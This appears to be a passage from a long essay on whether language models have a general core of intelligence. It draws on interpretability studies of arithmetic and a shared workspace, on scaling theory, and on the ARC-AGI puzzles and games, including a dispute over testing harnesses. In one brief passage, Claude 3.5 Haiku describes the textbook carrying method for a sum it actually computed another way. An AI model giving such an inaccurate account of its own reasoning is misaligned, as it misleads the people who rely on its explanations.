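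The answer comes from adding up the effects of several rules, none of which is enough alone. As a simplified example, suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts numbers ending in 8, and a third boosts numbers from 140 to 165. Many numbers get one or two of these boosts, but only 158 gets all three.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. They then knocked out all the neurons for one rule at a time. On questions that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. It fell less on other questions. The model could still answer many of the affected questions because other rules pointed to the right number. Knocking out the neurons for several of a question's rules together lowered accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to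 zero.

These models therefore use many narrow rules for a task that has a short general method, which schoolchildren learn. That is good evidence for the many-tools picture of arithmetic, but weaker evidence about intelligence as a whole, because a system with a general core might still use a specialised tool for sums. Llama 3 also reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't easily add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read digits separately might work differently. They also chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, so they could have missed a more uniform method unlike any that people use.

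The tools also overlap. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, and the rest also served another. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, found the same kind of sharing in a network trained only on arithmetic. They copied the working parts of a six-digit addition network into a larger one and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. After training, the network used the transplanted addition circuits for subtraction too. This shows that training can adapt a circuit built for one task to serve a second as well. It doesn't show that a network would develop shared circuits unaided, because this one started with the addition circuits in place.

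### Smooth progress from separate skills

Language models' average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. This looks more like a single ability growing than a model accumulating thousands of narrow rules, since each new rule might be expected to cause a jump. However, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that separate skills could produce the same curve.

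They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns skills in order of how often they are useful. Number the skills from the most used to the least used, and suppose that the share of predictions needing skill *k* is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), where *a* is a positive number. Once a network has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the rest. Adding up their shares gives, approximately:

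error ∝ 1/*n*^*a*

If *a* is 0.5, a network with four times as many skills has half the remaining error. Learning the thousandth skill removes only about 0.001% of the network's initial error, so the jump would be too small to notice in the average.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this reasoning to limits on size and data. With plenty of data, the network learns as many skills as it has room for, and the error falls as 1/*N*^*a*, where *N* is the network's size. With limited data, it learns only the skills that come up often enough, and the error falls as 1/*D*^(*a*/(1+*a*)), where *D* is the amount of different text. When *a* is 0.5, halving the remaining error takes four times the size or eight times the data. Training on the same text again doesn't add rare skills that the text lacks.

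Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial tasks. For language models, they sorted the models' predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the required pattern, a result they call tentative. More recent work also supports the idea of hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues measured a language model's error separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average concealed.

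But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates the benefit of longer training, though it accurately predicts the benefit of larger networks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the skills researchers extract automatically often don't match anything a person would recognise as a skill. The model also treats skills as independent, whereas networks tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If many later skills depend on a few early ones, those few could look like a core.

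Smooth progress therefore doesn't favor either the many-tools picture or a single steadily growing ability, since both would produce a smooth curve. The quantization model does offer a simple explanation for uneven performance, because a skill that people find easy, such as decoding a cipher with a shift of 12, may be rare in text.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also covers tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on planets' paths learns the shapes of the orbits or the law that explains them. A network that had learned Newton's law would have a compact mechanism for everything in its small domain.

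Their test, called an inductive bias probe, gives a trained network a little information about a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. If what the network had learned was organised around gravity, its predictions should have leaned towards the correct forces, but they did not. According to the summary in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network predicted orbits very accurately, but gravitational forces did not appear in its internal representations. This was true even when the network was the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

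Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is closely tied to what they had been trained to predict. Networks that did better on the probe also learned new tasks more easily when those tasks depended on the same rules. This links internal structure to transfer, because a network that has learned the general rule can reuse it.

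The orbit result has the same limitation as Bhatia's experiment with the 15 puzzle, since the network was trained only on orbits. For many centuries before Newton, people with general intelligence also predicted the positions of planets without knowing his general law, so accurate prediction evidently doesn't require it.

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that this sort of failure is typical of networks trained in the usual way. They hypothesize that a network's knowledge tends to be fractured, meaning that several disconnected pieces do what one could do, and entangled, meaning that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. For instance, such a network might add prices with one set of components and dates with another, and correcting how it adds dates might make its French worse.

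These faults would be hard to notice from outside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can behave identically on familiar data but respond differently when the situation changes. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect high scores alongside strange failures. The hypothesis would also fit the missing-core view, since Kumar and colleagues blame the training method, and a different method might produce a more unified network. But how far it applies to large language models has to be tested, and researchers have found much more sharing in those models than a strong version of the hypothesis would suggest.

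### Parts that work in several languages and contexts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which. They then tested their conclusions by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

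Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin", although the question didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had reached its answer at least partly by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, though it also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

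The researchers also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it used much of the same machinery each time. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English question, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although this required an unnaturally strong intervention. Haiku also shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did.

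Another experiment found evidence of planning. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the next line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

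In the addition experiments, Haiku combined partial rules, as did the models studied by Nikankin and colleagues. To work out 36 + 59, it used one group of features to estimate that the answer was near 92 and another to establish that it ended in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku instead described the textbook method of carrying the one.

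However, the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active outside explicit sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation ended, and in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995, which the feature helped the model predict. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

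The number of parts a task needs therefore doesn't determine how widely the model uses each part. Haiku adds using many small parts, as the many-tools picture predicts, but it uses the same parts for sums, star tables and bibliographies. This counts against the idea that it learns each kind of task from scratch. The shared parts don't amount to a core of general intelligence, because a component that adds 6 and 9 doesn't help the model with unrelated tasks such as writing a poem.

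Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they try, and that the published examples are successes. These examples show that a model can share components and plan ahead, but not how often it does. A failure like the car-wash answer could come from a part of the model where neither happens.

### A shared workspace

A later Anthropic study offers the best candidate so far for something that many unrelated tasks depend on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain has many specialised processors that work without our awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters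 a shared space that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

Researchers looked for the ideas that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity, if added, would make the model more likely to say that word then or later, on average over a thousand texts. Only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at any moment. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and they carry meaningful content only in the middle layers.

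Besides preparing speech, these patterns help the model work out answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activated the pattern for "spider" and answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, such replacements produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

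The model also used the same pattern for different purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tried swaps with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the workspace, or it may store numbers in a form that the method can't read.

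Other tasks didn't need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then answered as if the passage were French when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model evidently had the information in more than one place and used the workspace for only some tasks.

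The researchers suppressed the ten strongest workspace patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to say, and measured the effect on 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 scored at or near its normal level on some tasks and well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on others.

| Almost unaffected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| MMLU multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unstated middle step |
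| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Decoding a shift cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summaries |
| Picking the odd one out | Trivia questions and writing sonnets |

The damage extends to translating a text, decoding a cipher and completing an analogy, which have little in common on the surface, as one would expect if a core had been removed. The multiple-demand network in the human brain is a similar case. But nearly all the unaffected tasks let the model choose from what it is given, whereas the badly affected ones require it to produce something itself. The results may partly reflect that difference as well as how much reasoning each task requires.

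The MMLU result also bears on the general factor, because nine of the 12 tests Ilić and Gignac analysed came from MMLU. If Sonnet 4.5 can do almost as well on such tests without its workspace, differences in the quality of models' workspaces are unlikely to explain why models that do well on one of these tests do well on the others. Shared knowledge seems a better explanation. However, the comparison is indirect, because most of the models Ilić and Gignac studied were much smaller than Sonnet 4.5.

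Anthropic was studying its own models, but it also invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models. He repeated the central experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got the same main results. He is convinced that models have a space for intermediate results, but not that every claim about its properties is right or would hold for other models.

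### Whether the workspace is a core

The workspace meets two of the conditions for a core, because many different tasks use it and models do worse on them without it. It is less clear that the workspace solves problems. In the question about France, it holds "France", but other components have to supply "Paris" or "French". Removing the workspace could therefore disrupt any task that needs several components, even if it only passes information between them.

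A workspace might even be more useful to a model made of many tools. Nanda explains that if many circuits produce the idea of basketball and many others use it, the model benefits from representing it in one standard way, just as programmers agree on a format so that separate programs can exchange data. An idea that passes between only two circuits doesn't need the standard format. On this account, a common workspace is to be expected when many tools have to work together.

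The researchers' results with mathematics suggest that the workspace acts partly as a notepad. Removing it hurt performance on school word problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the model could read the intermediate results in its own text. A notepad helps with nearly every subject, but using one still requires knowledge of the subject.

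A defender of the core picture could reply that holding several ideas in mind and passing them to the right place is a large part of what we mean by general ability. This is reasonable, because tests of working memory correlate strongly with IQ in people. By this modest definition, today's models already have a core, which would support the coverage explanation. But the workspace isn't the learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because it doesn't let a model keep learning after training ends.

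Gurnee and colleagues don't know what determines which ideas enter the workspace, and this may matter most for whether there is a core. If one mechanism selects what is relevant in law, cookery and programming alike, it would be a much stronger candidate for the core than the workspace. If each subject has its own rules for what to bring in, the model is closer to a collection of separate tools that share information. The researchers also have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of neatly separated modules, so their study doesn't establish that the model is a collection of tools either.

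The method could help explain the car-wash failures. The experiment with the Spanish passage shows that a model can have an idea in its workspace without using it for its current task. If a model recommended walking while the need to bring the car was active inside it, a defender of the coverage explanation could fairly say that the model had the ability but a habit overrode it. If the idea never appeared, that would support the sceptic's account. Such a negative result would be hard to trust, though, because the method detects only ideas that have a one-word name, and "the car has to be there too" doesn't have one.

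## Which gaps have closed over time, and how

If models have a single core of general intelligence, their weaknesses should disappear together as it grows, whereas separate skills should improve one at a time. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good way to compare these predictions because their makers designed them to be easy for people and unfamiliar to models. Models started with very low scores on each of the three versions and now have very high ones.

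### The puzzles and the games

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The second version, released in March 2025, often uses rules with several steps. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later co-founded, runs the tests and describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

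The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified even if only two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. The second version was not easy for people either, since the average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

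Scores on the games depend on how few actions a player takes. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and a model needs *a* actions, its score for the level is:

(*h*/*a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people to finish a level gets 25% for it, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game with weights from 1 to 5, a model that finished only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean a model solves one game in ten. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

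### How the scores rose

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%. Four years later, the best entry reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. Language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version of ARC in March 2026.

Training models to reason also improved their mathematics and programming, which makes it one of the better examples of several gaps closing together. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the improvement was less general than this suggests, because reasoning models succeed where they already know enough about a field and can get exact feedback on their answers. Its position is close to the missing-core view. It considers the phrase "jagged intelligence" imprecise, arguing that the models are still tied to what they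 were trained on, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field.

The best score on the second version was about 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% that December, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026. The table compares scores on the second version with scores on the third, whose games were run with ARC Prize's own harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
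|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. When the games came out, the best score on them was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores reached 62.7% less than six months later. The announcement's 99.9% for Astra came from a different harness.

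GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all the puzzles but did badly at the games, which suggests that closing the first gap did not close the second. Smaller models still show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists nine models with scores on both tests between 7 October and 17 November 2026. Four scored at least 91% on the puzzles and at least 97% on the games. The other five scored between 57% and 82% on the puzzles but under 6% on the games.

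The nine models still rank in much the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.88. As with other benchmarks, a single ranking predicts which models do better, but not by how much. Squaring the efficiency exaggerates the drop between the two groups, and differences in harness may also explain some of it.

GPT-6.2, the leading model on that page, scores 100% on the games. This shouldn't be read as an improvement on Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses.

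### The harness dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly at ARC Prize's simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

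OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output text.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and its Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own context management. For Astra, that meant the two settings OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

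| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard column with its reasoning off than at the low setting, which supports OpenAI's explanation. Without private reasoning, a model probably does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. But lost reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off, when there was presumably little private reasoning to keep. Better handling of the game's history must account for much of the difference.

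Neither setting tells the model anything about the games, so Astra's ability to work out their rules must come mainly from the network itself. That isn't true of every harness. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers seem to have supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games.

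ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the Standard harness, because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Choosing what will matter later does look like part of general ability, and Astra lost 37 points when it depended on its own notes. But the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness seems better for testing how well a model manages with poor memory.

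The dispute also affects how sudden the September jump looks. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, the July model with an official score of 30.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says Nvidia also built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level. If these results hold up on the private games, much of the ability existed before Astra, but the Standard harness kept it from showing in the official score.

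### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this model as the point when artificial general intelligence arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay well ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. It called the result a step change. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

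Live Science also reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit ARC Prize's account of the Provider Adapter, which describes general memory settings. But comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading because the figures come from different harnesses. TNW points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

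How Astra played may be more informative than its scores. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were and what it planned to do. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze-solving program for one game, then added programs for combat and patrolling guards. Another program checked its predictions against what happened.

The tools Astra made were narrow, but it made them while playing. Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models can only fill in templates acquired in training and can't make new ones. A defender of that view could say that writing maze solvers is itself a familiar template, since programming courses teach it. Still, choosing and combining the right programs for an unexplained game is much closer to what Ruthenis thought was missing than giving a variable a nonsense name.

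### Patches and general gains

A developer can fix one weakness without making a model better at anything else. One way to detect such a narrow fix is to check whether scores also rose on tests nobody was targeting. For Astra, most of the available figures come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
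| Transcribing printed string quartets (maximum 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE, programming | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench, biology | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The large gain in reading sheet music is notable because few people would think that skill is related to video games. But OpenAI chose which results to publish and doesn't say which skills it trained for. The last row, an independent company's average over many tests, hardly changed, though TNW reports that it included both gains and losses. Astra made up facts less often than its predecessor but got worse at customer support for banking, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Growth in a single ability would not produce that pattern by itself.

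The improvement in Google's models looks more like a general gain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the new model a score of 53 on a later version of the index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the ARC-AGI games, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, though they may have been tested in different harnesses. But the models are more than seven months apart, so Google had enough time to work on many weaknesses separately.

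Another check is to change the task slightly and see whether the model still fails. In a sense, ARC Prize has done this twice, and both times models making progress on the old version did very badly on the new one. The new versions were also harder, so this doesn't prove that the earlier skill was superficial. A fairer check would keep a puzzle's rule and change only its appearance, such as its colours. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes controlled variations of ARC puzzles to test whether a solver's abstraction carries over, since the official score mostly depends on whether the final answer is right.

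The private games are a partial check of this kind, because ARC Prize deliberately made them harder than the 25 public ones and different from them. It also tried to keep the games distinct from each other. It suspected two games of being too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient: if two games each need a 100-line program and a single 120-line program solves both, they would pass, although their solutions could have 80 lines in common. Even so, Astra's near-perfect score is hard to explain by a separate trick for each game. Astra must have used some methods for exploring and planning that work across many of them.

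It also matters whether developers trained on the format, and for the two puzzle versions they probably did. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which is the code that ARC-AGI uses. Developers can have a model invent and solve puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of what the private test contains, even if the test never leaks. The colour code shows that the format was in the model's training data, but not how much this raised its score.

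There is no comparable sign for the games. OpenAI states that its two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether Astra's training included similar games. The benchmark was well known and offered a share of a $2 million prize fund, so developers had good reason to train models for it.

Together, the checks suggest that practice explains much of the improvement on the puzzles, and that the improvement on the games reflects something broader. It is much less clear how far this extends beyond games with fixed rules.

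### Counting letters

The same checks give a mixed result for counting the Rs in "strawberry", which became a standing joke about chatbots in 2024.

Other skills improved at about the same time. Models trained to reason at length can spell a word out and count as they go, and o1 also became much better at related tasks such as making acronyms from second letters. That suggests a method that works for any word. But models kept failing on variations of the question. In August 2025, a year after the strawberry joke spread, people found that GPT-5 could insist that "blueberry" has three Bs. It still got the question wrong when it answered quickly, although slower reasoning could handle it.

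Developers also worked on this failure directly. In early 2025, Anthropic's published instructions for Claude told the model to number each letter before giving a count. This patch was written for one kind of mistake, but it supplies a general procedure. The strawberry question is now useless as a test because its answer is all over the internet. A better test would use a made-up string of letters and allow the model to write only the number.

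So this gap closed partly because models learned a widely useful habit, and partly because people pointed out where to use it. That gives little support to either the core picture or the many-tools picture. It fits the coverage explanation fairly well, but only if a model that has the procedure and fails to use it still counts as having the ability.

### Whether the unevenness will last

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that jaggedness may be a lasting feature of AI. Training will keep improving models faster on tasks that are much easier to check. Much human work also depends on context that is hard to give a model, such as informal agreements between colleagues. Neither reason depends on whether models have a single core of general intelligence. A very able person starting a new job would also do badly without that context.

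Later that year, Mollick made the related argument that a system that is excellent at most of a job may still be unable to finish it because of one bottleneck. He described an AI system that redid about twelve work-years of medical literature reviews in two days, but couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person has to do the rest, the whole job goes at most ten times faster. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Removing a small weakness can therefore look like a sudden leap in ability, even when little about the model has changed.

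However, models have overcome individual failures very quickly. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked how a model that worked on unsolved mathematics could beat fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people find fairly easy. This misreads the score, which isn't the share of games beaten. The article also noted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, had done so by early September. Models also closed most of their gap with people on ClockBench within a year.

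A list of silly mistakes meant to show that AI lacks some basic ability will probably go out of date. But published failures aren't a fair sample of all failures. Once a mistake becomes famous, it enters the training text and developers have a reason to fix it, while a weakness nobody has written about may remain. The speed at which famous failures disappear is therefore better evidence of developers' attention than of how quickly models are becoming general. Keeping a list of failures private for a year and then retesting them would provide better evidence of generality.

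Both sides could be right, because the general level of performance can rise without becoming more even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's z-scores on five abilities, measured against people, are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If every score rises by 2.5, they become 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The standard deviation is 1.41 in both cases, so the profile is exactly as uneven as before. But the model has gone from being below the average person on two abilities to being above on all five. (The jaggedness index would fall to 0.97 if it clipped scores at 3, which would be an effect of the clipping alone.)

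In that situation, the model would still be much better at some things than at others, and its weak abilities would slow down any job that needed all five. But people would see far fewer absurd mistakes, so they might conclude that jaggedness was over. The newest models may be heading this way. Mollick found that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining faults were mostly lapses of judgement, not simple errors. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, trailed rivals in programming and knowledge work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).
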